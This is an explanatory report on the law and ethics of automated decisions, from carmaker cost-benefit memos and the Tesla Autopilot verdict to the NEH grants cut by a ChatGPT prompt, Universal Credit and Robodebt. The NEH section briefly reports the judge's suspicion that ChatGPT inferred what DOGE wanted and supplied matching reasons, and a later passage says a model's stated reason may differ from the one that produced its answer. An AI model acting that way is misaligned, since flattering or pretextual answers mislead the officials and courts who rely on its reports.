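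General Motors had a similar document. In 1973 one of its engineers, Edward Ivey, also valued a life at $200,000 and calculated that preventing every fatal fuel fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that it was impossible to put a value on human life. Years later a speeding drunk driver hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and Patricia Anderson, her four children and a friend were severely burned. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded them $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to about $1.1 billion.

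According to the plaintiffs, GM could have removed the danger by moving the tank, at a cost of $8.59 per car. Ivey's memo covered fuel fires in general and predated the car by six years, so it does not by itself prove that GM rejected this particular change to save $6.39. But anyone who applied Ivey's figure would have rejected it. Viscusi recalculates the benefit with a life valued at $7 million and gets $77 per car, about nine times the cost. GM's method was defensible, and with a sensible value for a life it would have justified moving the tank. One juror objected to the whole approach, telling reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

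Viscusi suspects that verdicts like these taught carmakers not to write such analyses. In 2014 GM recalled millions of cars, many of them for an ignition switch that it then linked to thirteen deaths. The report of its internal investigation ran to 315 pages and mentioned no economic study of the switch. Using the government's value of $9.1 million per life, Viscusi calculates that preventing those deaths was worth $118 million, while a recall would have cost about $100 million. He admits that nobody knows whether fear of juries explains the lack of a study. A company that skips the analysis still makes the tradeoff, and is more likely to get it wrong.

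### What the Tesla jury punished

The largest recent award over driving software did not depend on a memo of this kind. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to find his phone, and the car went through a flashing red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* reports that in August 2025 a jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

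The plaintiffs attacked Autopilot's design and promotion, arguing that Tesla let people use it on roads it was not built for and encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury was therefore not punishing a programmed choice between victims, or a firm that had openly put a price on a life. Tesla's argument that McGee misused the system persuaded the jury to put most of the blame on him, but not to excuse what Tesla had told its customers.

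The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was pending that summer. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $128 million.

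### Do people judge a machine differently?

Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) conclude in *How Humans Judge Machines* that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They gave Americans dozens of scenarios in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. In one, a tsunami is approaching a town, and the decision-maker can either save half the inhabitants for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with an even chance of failure. When the full evacuation failed, participants judged an algorithm more harshly than a politician who had taken the same gamble, because they gave the politician some credit for trying to save everybody. A firm whose robotaxi swerves may therefore get little credit for the car's lack of malice.

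The pattern is different for discrimination. Bigman and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, reported eight studies about hiring that disadvantaged women. Although the women were harmed either way, participants were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, because they were less inclined to think it prejudiced. They were also less willing to hold the company legally liable. This is compatible with the crash findings if people judge discrimination mainly by motive and crashes mainly by damage. In that case, the absence of malice would help the home-care agency more than the robotaxi firm if the agency's formula turned out to disadvantage some group.

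Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) looked more directly at tradeoffs in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs Because of Algorithms' Consequentialist Decision Strategies*. Participants expected algorithms to maximise some measured result, and disliked that way of making morally important choices. They also objected to human employees trained to maximise outcomes, so at least part of the hostility is to the method rather than to algorithms themselves. The robotaxi's rule is the kind of method they disliked, and replacing the software with a human driver trained to follow the same rule would not remove the objection.

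### How much does consistency count?

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980 that people judge a procedure by six criteria. It should be *consistent* across people and over time, *free of bias* (including the decision-maker's self-interest), based on *accurate* information, *correctable*, *representative* of the concerns of those it affects, and *ethical*. The home-care formula does well on consistency. It may do badly on accuracy if the questionnaire records an amputee as having no foot problems, and on correctability if nobody can change the score.

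How much each criterion appears to matter depends on what researchers ask. When people considered hypothetical decisions about how to divide something, consistency often ranked among the most important criteria. It mattered much less when Tom Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) asked Chicago residents about their own recent dealings with the police and courts. They cared more about whether the officials were honest and tried to be fair, whether they could put their own case, and whether someone could correct a mistake.

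One likely reason is that people seldom know how an official treated anyone else. The man whose care fell to 30 hours can complain of inconsistency only if he hears that his neighbour kept 50, but he can notice without any comparison that the assessor never asked how he gets out of bed.

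## Is a government decision non-arbitrary under US law because everyone got the same rule?

If the home-care agency were part of the US federal government, the man who lost 20 hours a week could ask a court to set its formula aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The states have similar statutes. American courts mainly want to know why an agency chose its way of scoring people's answers. It might not be enough for the agency to prove that it scored everyone's answers in the same way, even though that would show it wasn't arbitrary in the everyday sense of treating people differently on a whim.

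Justice Elena Kagan wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Judulang v. Holder* (2011) that an agency setting policy must give "a reasoned explanation for its action". She called this "not a high bar" but "an unwavering one".

### What an agency has to explain

The modern test for arbitrariness comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety regulator had required carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. In 1981 it dropped the requirement, because carmakers planned to use automatic belts in nearly every car and people could unhook them. The Supreme Court held that even if this was a good reason to doubt the belts, it did not justify giving up on airbags, and the regulator had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court found the decision arbitrary even though it treated every carmaker alike.

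Under *State Farm*, an agency has to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. It fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or if it ignored an important part of the problem. It also fails if its explanation contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to expertise. Judges may not replace the agency's policy with one they prefer.

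The explanation has to be the agency's own. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Commission thought earlier court decisions required this, but the Supreme Court held that they did not. The Commission's lawyers also offered other reasons, which the Court refused to consider because the Commission had not relied on them when it decided. The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result for new reasons, and won in 1947. So lawyers could not defend the home-care formula with a justification the agency had not relied on when it adopted the formula.

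The reason also has to be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question all along and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court thought asking the question could have been reasonable, but it sent the decision back because the stated reason was contrived.

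Inconsistency can count against an agency when it changes a policy. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to start treating a single swear word on live television as indecent, after years of letting such slips pass. An agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It has to explain more if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. The home-care agency would probably owe the man this fuller explanation, since he had arranged his life around 50 hours of help.

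### The rule that Judulang faced

Joel Judulang moved from the Philippines to the United States in 1974, when he was eight, and lived there lawfully from then on. In 1988 he took part in a fight in which someone else shot and killed a person. He pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter and received a suspended sentence. In 2005, after he pleaded guilty to a theft offence, the government moved to deport him for the manslaughter.

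American immigration law has one list of crimes for which officials can refuse to let a non-citizen into the country, and another for which they can deport someone who already lives there. Until 1996, section 212(c) allowed the Attorney General to make exceptions for long-term residents who were trying to return from abroad. It did not originally mention deportation, but officials extended it to deportation cases because treating the two situations differently led to odd results. In a 1940 case, a resident with a larceny conviction had travelled abroad and come back without being stopped. When officials found him a few months later, Attorney General Robert Jackson let him ask for an exception because he could have asked for one at the border. This practice eventually left residents who had never travelled worse off than those who had, until a federal appeals court held in 1976 that the difference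 violated equal protection. Congress has since repealed the provision, but residents who pleaded guilty before the repeal can still use it.

To decide which deportable residents could ask for an exception, the Board of Immigration Appeals compared the category of crime in the deportation charge with the categories on the entry list. A resident could ask only if the charged category and one on the list covered roughly the same crimes. It was not enough that his own crime fell into both. The government had charged Judulang with a "crime of violence", and the closest category on the entry list was crimes "involving moral turpitude". His crime, manslaughter, belongs to both. But the first category also includes simple assault, minor burglary and unauthorised use of a vehicle, and the second does not. The Board refused to consider an exception for Judulang because of these other crimes, which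 had nothing to do with his case.

All nine justices found this policy arbitrary. Kagan wrote that the Court would have reversed the policy "in an instant" if the Board had chosen by flipping a coin, and that the presence of minor burglaries in one category was just as irrelevant. The Board's method had to be at least loosely connected to the purposes of immigration law or the sensible running of the immigration system. Comparing the categories had no bearing on whether Judulang should be allowed to stay.

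The rule also did not ensure that the Board treated like cases alike. Kagan gives the example of someone who arrived in 1984 and committed manslaughter in 1988. He could ask for an exception if an official charged him with a crime of moral turpitude committed within five years of arrival, but not if the official charged him with a crime of violence. The government gave the Court no reason to think that officials chose between the charges according to any scheme. Two people with identical histories could therefore get opposite results even though the Board applied the same rule to both.

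The Board also compared categories inconsistently. It refused exceptions to people charged with sexually abusing a child because the entry list's "moral turpitude" category covers so many other crimes. But it found the entry list's drug category close enough to the deportation category for drug trafficking, even though the entry category also includes simple possession.

The government argued that the rule had a long history. Kagan answered that "arbitrary agency action becomes no less so by simple dint of repetition", and that flipping coins would be as arbitrary on the thousandth try as on the first. She also disputed the history itself, since the Board had moved between several approaches since the 1950s and had settled on this one only in 2005. *Judulang* therefore did not involve an agency that had kept to one rule for decades, but Kagan's remark about coin flips strongly suggests that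 such a record would not have made a difference.

The government also argued that the rule saved time and money because a few decisions about categories could settle many cases. Agencies often give the same reason for automating decisions. Kagan accepted that cost can matter but wrote that "cheapness alone cannot save an arbitrary agency policy". If it could, she reasoned, the Board could lawfully decide cases by flipping coins. She also suspected that the government was exaggerating the savings.

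*Judulang* still leaves agencies considerable freedom. The Court did not require the Board to treat deportation and entry alike, and it allowed the Board to look for another rule that was just as cheap. Even a random draw can be lawful when Congress calls for one, as it did with the Diversity Visa Lottery. The home-care formula as a whole would probably survive this test, because needing help with washing and eating is plainly relevant to how many hours of care a person should get. The formula's question about foot problems is more vulnerable, because an agency that counts an amputee as having no foot problems has arguably ignored an important part of the problem it is meant to address.

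### One prompt for every grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and similar work. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal trial judge in New York, ruled that ending the grants was unlawful. Her opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes how the government chose which grants to end.

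President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and some related subjects. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection to those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office set up by Trump, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, wanted to find more grants to end among those the staff had rated "not applicable".

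Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to explain the answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a museum display about whaling, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. It also answered yes for a new edition of ancient Roman laws, with the explanation that the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asked DOGE to spare projects whose explanations showed no connection with DEI, but Fox and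 Cavanaugh refused.

Fox used the same question for every description, but this provided little consistency because he left ChatGPT to decide for each grant what counted as DEI. A separate problem is that a language model might not give the same answer twice. The recipients also knew nothing of the test when they applied for their grants. DOGE's exceptions were hard to explain too. It spared only about 40 of the Biden-era grants, including one that added 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an encyclopedia of Virginia. When a lawyer asked McDonald why that grant survived while others related to inclusiveness did not, he had no idea.

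ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that Cavanaugh testified he did not regret the income people might have lost, because reducing the federal deficit was more important. He may well have been sincere, and he could say he had no wish to hurt anyone, but neither point answered any of the grounds on which the government lost.

### Why the government lost

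McMahon held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Congress can decline to fund a whole category of activity, and the government can choose its own message when it pays people to deliver it. But NEH grants support private people's own ideas, and the government may not withdraw them because it dislikes the viewpoint it thinks they express. She found that DOGE had ended 1,057 grants solely because it thought they related to DEI. Many had no such connection, but the government's reason for ending them still violated the First Amendment. She also held that targeting grants because they dated from the Biden administration penalised people for a perceived political association.

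The government had also violated equal protection. Before he used ChatGPT, Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". ChatGPT's explanations often depended on the race or sex of the people a project was about. One concerned a film about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. Fox testified that the film counted as DEI because "it's focused on a singular race". When the government classifies by race, it must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. This test is just as strict when officials have good motives, so proving that nobody at DOGE bore the recipients malice would not have helped. Applying the classification to every grant made the violation more widespread.

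The remaining ground was DOGE's lack of authority. Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chairman, advised by a council of private citizens, and gave DOGE no power over the grants. The government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was purely advisory. Yet McDonald wrote to Fox that "it's your decision" whether to keep funding a project, and DOGE's staff wrote the termination letters and sent them under McDonald's name.

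The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and chosen the criterion, and the government could not name a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation and spared the grant. She also pointed to the lawyers whom judges have punished for citing cases that a chatbot invented, most of whom apologised instead of blaming ChatGPT.

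### What McMahon did not decide

Some of the plaintiffs also argued that ending the grants was arbitrary and capricious, but McMahon did not rule on that claim because they would get the same remedy on the other grounds. They had also conceded that two emergency orders the Supreme Court issued in 2025 appeared to rule the claim out for now. Those orders cast doubt on whether ordinary federal courts can hear such claims about cancelled grants, which may instead belong in a special court for contract disputes with the government.

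The duty to give reasons still mattered earlier in the case. The government first produced 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which explained how the grants had been chosen. Citing *State Farm* and *Department of Commerce*, McMahon ruled in December 2025 that she could not review a decision without the materials behind it. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, and these and the testimony that followed revealed Fox's use of ChatGPT.

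If she had decided the claim, the government would probably have lost that too. One version of the termination letter said the recipient's grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, but DOGE had not checked whether any recipient was complying. The letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. Under *Chenery* the government would have had to defend the reasons in its letters, and under *Department of Commerce* it would have had trouble showing that those were its real reasons. Some recipients had also relied heavily on their grants. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing a book about a temple theft, says NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job.

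McMahon's injunction permanently forbids the government to give any effect to the terminations. NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), an encyclopedia entry dated 30 June. The appeal in the case is the plaintiffs'. The American Council of Learned Societies, or ACLS (2026), said in its statement on the ruling that it was still pursuing claims about closed NEH offices and programmes, and that a federal appeals court would hear argument on 29 May.

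### The Arkansas formula

Home care recipients in Arkansas also won without a ruling that the state's formula was arbitrary. Arvind Salem writes in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) that the state hired a software company in 2016 to automate its assessments, and that the program cut care for recipients including the amputee with no "foot problems". The 2018 ruling rested on the state's inadequate public notice of the new method.

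This ground is narrower than the one in *Judulang*, where the Board needed a better rule. Arkansas could in principle have reissued the same formula with proper notice. But that notice would have let a carer see the scoring system in advance and ask how it would treat an amputee, giving the state a chance to correct the mistake before it cut anyone's hours.

### Can an agency give reasons for a learned rule?

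The Arkansas formula had flaws that a person could find by reading it. An agency that uses a learned model may have to defend a rule that nobody can check that way. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a wide range of views on whether an agency can defend such a rule. Eden Sarid and Omri Ben-Zvi think "something is lost" when a public body relies on an algorithm's prediction. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr think such worries are overblown and that inscrutability should not stop officials from using machine learning.

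The argument for their view is that an agency can explain a great deal about a model without explaining each prediction. It can say what the model predicts, what data the engineers used, how officials use the results and how often the model was wrong in tests. Courts already review technical forecasts, such as how much nuclear waste will leak from long-term storage, and judges do not need to be physicists to ask whether the agency checked its work.

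David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho, who studied how two federal agencies use machine learning, take a middle position. They doubt that the Act's existing requirements will do much to guide or constrain these systems, and they want a new way to hold agencies accountable. They worry more that judges will have no good way to stop bad models than that judges will strike down useful ones.

The note similarly argues that an agency can probably satisfy the arbitrary-and-capricious test on paper by documenting a model's design, training and testing, but that this will sometimes leave the public with little understanding of the decision. Its three hypothetical rules show that much depends on how the agency uses the model.

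In the easiest case, the Securities and Exchange Commission uses a model to flag companies that may be breaking its regulations. The model flags an unusual number of companies that lend out securities for short periods. The Commission's enforcement records and understanding of the market support this finding, so it requires such companies to disclose more. The Commission used the model only to decide where to look, and its staff can defend the rule with ordinary evidence, so it would hardly matter if nobody could explain why the model flagged those companies.

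The Food and Drug Administration has a harder time. It trains a model on reports of side effects and then runs it on hypothetical drugs. The model predicts that oral drugs with a particular chemical structure and certain ingredients are extremely likely to harm children. Nobody at the agency knows why, and the agency's past data cannot confirm the pattern, but the model has done very well in earlier tests. The agency therefore demands extra testing for every such drug.

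*Judulang* is a poor precedent for striking down this rule because the agency cannot explain the connection. The Board's method in that case was completely transparent, but it had nothing to do with whether anyone deserved to stay in the country. If the drug model predicts harm, its results are plainly relevant to which drugs need more testing, even though nobody understands them. The agency would have to show, with more than a single overall accuracy figure, that the model is still accurate for drugs unlike those in its earlier tests, and a court should press it hard on that point.

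In the last example, the Social Security Administration trains a model on old disability claims and officials' decisions on them. The model approves new claims that look almost certain to succeed and sends those that look hopeless to a slower queue. In tests on these clear cases, it is as accurate as the human decision-makers, but it has probably learned their mistakes too. If officials have always misjudged a rare illness, the model may do the same to every claimant who has it, and those claimants will also wait longer. Some people already wait more than two years for a hearing. Even if the agency used the same model for everybody, it would still have to explain why past decisions were a good guide to who is disabled.

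*Machine Rulemaking* recommends paying more attention to a rule after it takes effect, including letting the public examine the model's performance. This seems right, because even a model that is never changed can become less accurate as the world changes. A court normally judges an agency's decision on the information the agency had at the time, so a model that deserved to pass review in its first year could be making bad decisions in its fifth.

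Salem is more pessimistic, because an agency must not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, and with an opaque model it may not know whether it has. His example is a model that Amazon built to choose among job applicants. It was trained on résumés that came mostly from men and began to mark down any that contained the word "women's". Amazon's engineers tried to remove the bias but gave up because they could not be sure that they had removed all of it. Having the model generate an explanation does not solve this, since the stated reason may not be the one that produced its answer. Salem compares this mismatch to the problem of pretext in *Department of Commerce*.

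One reply is that judges cannot observe officials' reasoning directly either. They instead check whether the agency followed a sound procedure and gave sensible reasons. Salem answers that courts accept this limit because government has to rely on people, whereas agencies can do without AI. He adds that officials swear oaths, that whistleblower laws protect them, and that freedom-of-information laws discourage them from misrepresenting what they did.

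This answer is only partly convincing, because those safeguards still apply to the officials who choose a model and act on its results. In the NEH case, the court had Fox's exact prompt and ChatGPT's explanations for one grant after another, which is more than it would have had if he had read the descriptions and decided himself. But the explanations do not show how ChatGPT reached its answers. McMahon suspected that it might have inferred what DOGE wanted to hear and supplied matching reasons.

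Salem's point about suppliers is harder to answer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that over half of the agencies it reviewed mainly buy generative AI products and services instead of developing their own. Commercial licences often keep the training data and the design secret, even from the agency. If the home-care agency bought a model on those terms, it might be able to prove that it ran the same software on everyone's questionnaire, but not be able to tell a court what information the software used.

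## Can a rule be unlawful because it is applied without exception?

American courts concentrate on an agency's reasons for its rule. English courts also consider whether officials are willing to depart from it. If Parliament has left a public body to decide case by case, the body acts unlawfully by following a policy so rigidly that it will not consider a person's circumstances. Lawyers call this *fettering of discretion*. An agency's claim that it has never made an exception may therefore be evidence against it.

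### The £20 cylinders

The leading case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A 1966 Act allowed the Board of Trade to pay businesses a grant, normally 20% of what they spent on new plant. British Oxygen spent over £4 million in three years on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The Board had a rule against paying grants on items that cost less than £25, so the company stood to lose at least £800,000. It argued that the Board could not bind itself in this way.

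Lord Reid disagreed. He thought that a ministry which has handled a multitude of similar applications will almost certainly have "a policy so precise that it could well be called a rule". He didn't object to that, as long as the ministry would still listen to anyone with something new to say. It didn't have to hold a hearing, and its officials had carefully considered everything British Oxygen told them. Viscount Dilhorne, however, thought it rather pointless to consider applications that the policy was bound to defeat, although people could still ask the Board to change the policy.

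Suppose the man who lost 20 hours of home care lives in England, and the law leaves the number of hours to the agency. The agency is allowed to use a formula and to let software calculate almost every award. The man writes to explain that someone has to turn him over twice a night to prevent pressure sores, which the questionnaire doesn't ask about. If an official with the power to change his hours considers the letter and decides that 30 hours is still enough, he will probably lose a legal challenge. But if the staff reply that they cannot alter what the software calculates, they have unlawfully fettered the agency's discretion, even if they would have sent everybody the same reply.

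He would have a weaker case if his letter said only that 30 hours was too few, since the agency presumably thought about that when it adopted the formula.

An agency's power to override its software is weak evidence that it considers individual cases if it never uses that power. If 5,000 people a year ask the agency to reconsider and it never changes an award, a judge might suspect that nobody reads the requests, though an exceptionally good formula could produce the same record.

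The agency could avoid this problem if the formula were part of the legislation. Officials would then be legally required to award whatever the formula produces and would have no discretion to fetter, so the man would have to challenge the legislation itself.

### Equal treatment after Gallaher

The man also complained that a neighbour with the same needs kept 50 hours. This complaint carries less weight in English law than he might expect.

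In 2008 several companies under investigation for fixing tobacco prices, including Gallaher, admitted wrongdoing to the Office of Fair Trading in return for smaller penalties. One of them, TM Retail, asked what would happen if other companies appealed. The Office assured TM Retail that it would benefit from any successful appeal without bringing its own. Six companies later appealed and won. The Office repaid TM Retail's penalty but refused to repay Gallaher, which had neither appealed nor received an assurance.

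A lower court held that this was unlawful unequal treatment. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *R (Gallaher Group Ltd and others) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018). The justices held that domestic administrative law has no distinct principle of equal treatment, and that consistency is "a generally desirable objective, but not an absolute rule". Someone who has been treated worse than another person must rely on an established ground, such as irrationality or a broken promise. The Office had a rational explanation for the difference, because TM Retail had relied on the assurance and would have had a strong case for appealing late if the Office had broken it. Lord Sumption added that the mistake was giving the assurance to TM Retail, not failing to give it to the others.

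If the neighbour kept 50 hours because a clerk misread his form, the agency does not have to repeat the mistake for the other man. But if the agency can't explain the difference at all, its decision starts to look irrational. Wilberg (2020) argues in *A Duty of Consistency?* that *Gallaher* also preserves an older duty to decide consistently with relevant policy guidelines. That duty would help the man if the agency's guidelines recommended 50 hours for someone with his needs.

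### Should consistency be a ground of its own?

Perry (2023), in *Consistency in Administrative Law*, thinks courts should go further, and starts from a case with two very similar claimants. Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey spent eighteen years in prison for a murder before it emerged that the police had fabricated the evidence. Both were entitled to compensation, but the assessors could take their long criminal records into account. Robinson's assessor deducted 10% and Hickey's deducted 25%, although Hickey's record was no worse. The courts upheld both decisions because each was reasonable on its own. Lord Bingham said the second assessor was not even entitled to follow an earlier decision he thought wrong.

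Perry agrees that officials should not repeat mistakes. He accepts only that when the earlier decision was correct, fairness is a reason to decide a like case the same way. But if the two assessors were equally likely to be right, the second has the same chance of being correct whether he follows the first or departs from him, and if he follows a correct decision he is also being fair. Perry compares this to choosing between two pinball machines with the same odds, one of which gives winners an extra free turn. An official should therefore follow the earlier decision unless he is more likely than his predecessor to be right. Once a claimant has shown that someone in a like case was treated better, Perry wants courts to require the official to prove that he is more likely to be right. Both assessors were eminent barristers with the same information, so Perry tentatively concludes that Hickey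 should have lost only 10%.

This gives whoever decides first a lot of power. If Hickey's assessor had gone first, the same argument would have favoured taking 25% from both men. But the argument would help the man in the home-care case, because the earlier like case is his own. A nurse gave him 50 hours and his condition has not changed, so the agency would have to show that its formula was more likely than the nurse to be right.

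Foran (2020), in *Against Consistency as a Ground of Review*, opposes any legal duty of consistency. A public body can treat everyone equally by treating everyone equally badly, which suggests that equal treatment is not valuable for its own sake. He also argues that the duty would clash with the rule against fettering discretion, because a body cannot be acting unlawfully both when it departs from its practice and when it refuses to. If the law permits some departures, judges need a way to tell which ones. Using the existing grounds of review would make the new one redundant, while using other standards would draw judges into the political merits of policy.

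Public Law for Everyone's *Consistency as a free-standing principle of administrative law?* (2018) responds to the charge that a doctrine of consistency would be redundant. English courts already protect *legitimate expectations*, which arise when a public body has promised something or has an established policy. They use rationality or proportionality to decide whether the body may disappoint the expectation, yet nobody considers the doctrine redundant, because it identifies when the body must justify itself. A doctrine of consistency could similarly specify how settled a practice must be before a departure needs explaining. The article also criticises the use of rationality as a catch-all, quoting a 2013 lecture in which Lord Carnwath, who later wrote the main judgment in *Gallaher*, described judges deciding that something had gone wrong and then looking for "a legal hook to hang it on".

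The conflict between consistency and the rule against fettering is less serious than Foran suggests, because an agency can explain its departures from past practice and still consider unusual cases. The two duties would conflict only if consistency were absolute, which neither Perry nor *Public Law for Everyone* proposes. Foran's worry about judges and policy is harder to dismiss, because someone has to decide how good an explanation must be. For the man with the luckier neighbour, which view is right may matter less than whether the agency has any explanation.

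### Two wages in one month

English courts can also find a rule irrational because it lacks an exception. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, uses monthly assessment periods that start on the day of the month when the person first claimed. Software adds up the pay that employers report in each period. Parents and some other claimants have a *work allowance*, an amount they can earn without losing benefit. In 2018, each pound of pay above that amount reduced the award by 63 pence.

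Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with a young daughter, earned £472 a month. The school paid her on the last working day of the month, and her assessment periods began on the last day of the month. When that day fell on a weekend or bank holiday, her wages arrived early. The software then counted two wages in one period and often none in the next. With her maximum award of about £950 and the 2018 allowance of £192, the sums come out like this:

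| Wages in the period | Deduction | Award |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63% × (£472 − £192) = £176.40 | £773.60 |
| Two | 63% × (£944 − £192) = £473.76 | £476.24 |
| None | £0 | £950.00 |

She receives £1,547.20 in benefit over two ordinary months, but only £1,426.24 when one month has two wages and the other has none. She loses the £120.96 difference because she cannot use the allowance in a month with no recorded pay. This happened four times in 2018, so she lost about £484 that year and had to budget for awards that kept rising and falling.

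The software made the same calculation for everyone. But another claimant, Claire Woods, had a sister whose assessment period began on the 15th and who never had this problem. The government's barrister accepted that the effect was arbitrary and that there was no policy reason for it. He argued that a system for millions of people needs clear lines and automatic calculation. Officials said that changing the software would cost at least £7.35 million and that correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half.

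In the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), Lady Justice Rose accepted that clear lines produce hard cases, such as someone who just misses the minimum age of 18. This problem was different because anyone with a calendar could predict it years ahead. It might affect 85,000 claimants, who could do nothing to avoid it, and it undermined the government's aim of encouraging work. Woods had given up pursuing a career in the National Health Service, which pays its staff on the last working day of the month. Rose did not believe that programmers were unable to make the software recognise an early payday. She held that no reasonable minister would have refused to solve the problem.

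Rose did not want officials to judge each case individually. A lower court had interpreted the regulations as allowing adjustments whenever pay related to a different period. Rose rejected this interpretation, partly because the system depended on a calculation that a computer could perform. She thought ministers could write a narrow exception instead. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) describes the exception they wrote, which lets the department move a monthly wage to another period so that only one counts in each. Software can apply the corrected rule as uniformly as the old one.

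The Court of Appeal soon made clear that *Johnson* had limits. Universal Credit exempts households from a cap on their benefits if the claimant earns enough in the month. In 2020 the threshold was £604, the monthly equivalent of 16 hours a week at the minimum wage. Someone who worked exactly those hours but was paid every four weeks would receive about £558 each time and miss the exemption in eleven months out of twelve. One claimant in this position lost almost £500 a month. A High Court judge found the rule irrational, but the Court of Appeal overturned his decision in October 2021, as Hall reports in *UC*. In the judgment, published on BAILII, Lord Justice Underhill wrote that courts cannot judge such schemes "by the standard of perfection", and that removing the problem would mean changing at least one basic element of the scheme, such as its reliance on actual monthly receipts.

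### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved a cruder mistake about timing. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared benefit claimants' reported fortnightly earnings with tax office records of their annual pay. When the two didn't seem to match, it asked claimants to explain, sometimes about jobs they had left years earlier. If they did not supply payslips or other details, the system often divided their annual pay by 26 and treated the average as their earnings for each fortnight.

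Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her annual pay is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the system concludes that the government overpaid her by

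13 × 50% × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850.

She owes nothing. A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported it correctly would face no such demand, because the average is accurate for him. The formula gives the wrong result only for her, although both earned the same amount over the year.

The average also understated what the woman earned while she was working, but this didn't cancel out the other error, because she was not claiming benefit then and there was nothing to refund. A single official who misunderstood averaging might have raised a few false debts before a colleague noticed. The scheme repeated the mistake for people with uneven earnings across the country, and the government demanded at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

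Under Robodebt, people could send in their payslips, but a person who had lost them, or never received the letter, could end up owing money calculated from an average of their income. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, which an average could not show. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averages alone could not establish the debt of one claimant, Deanna Amato, and it later agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of people.

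In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way would not comply with the law. Robodebt is therefore hard to describe as an innocent programming error, even if nobody involved wanted to hurt the people who received the letters.

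The government had already settled a class action for A$112 million in 2020. After the Royal Commission, the claimants tried to reopen the case, alleging misfeasance in public office, a tort that covers officials who knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers. In September 2025 the government settled by agreeing to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, so no court decided whether the officials had committed misfeasance.

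### Automated decisions in European law

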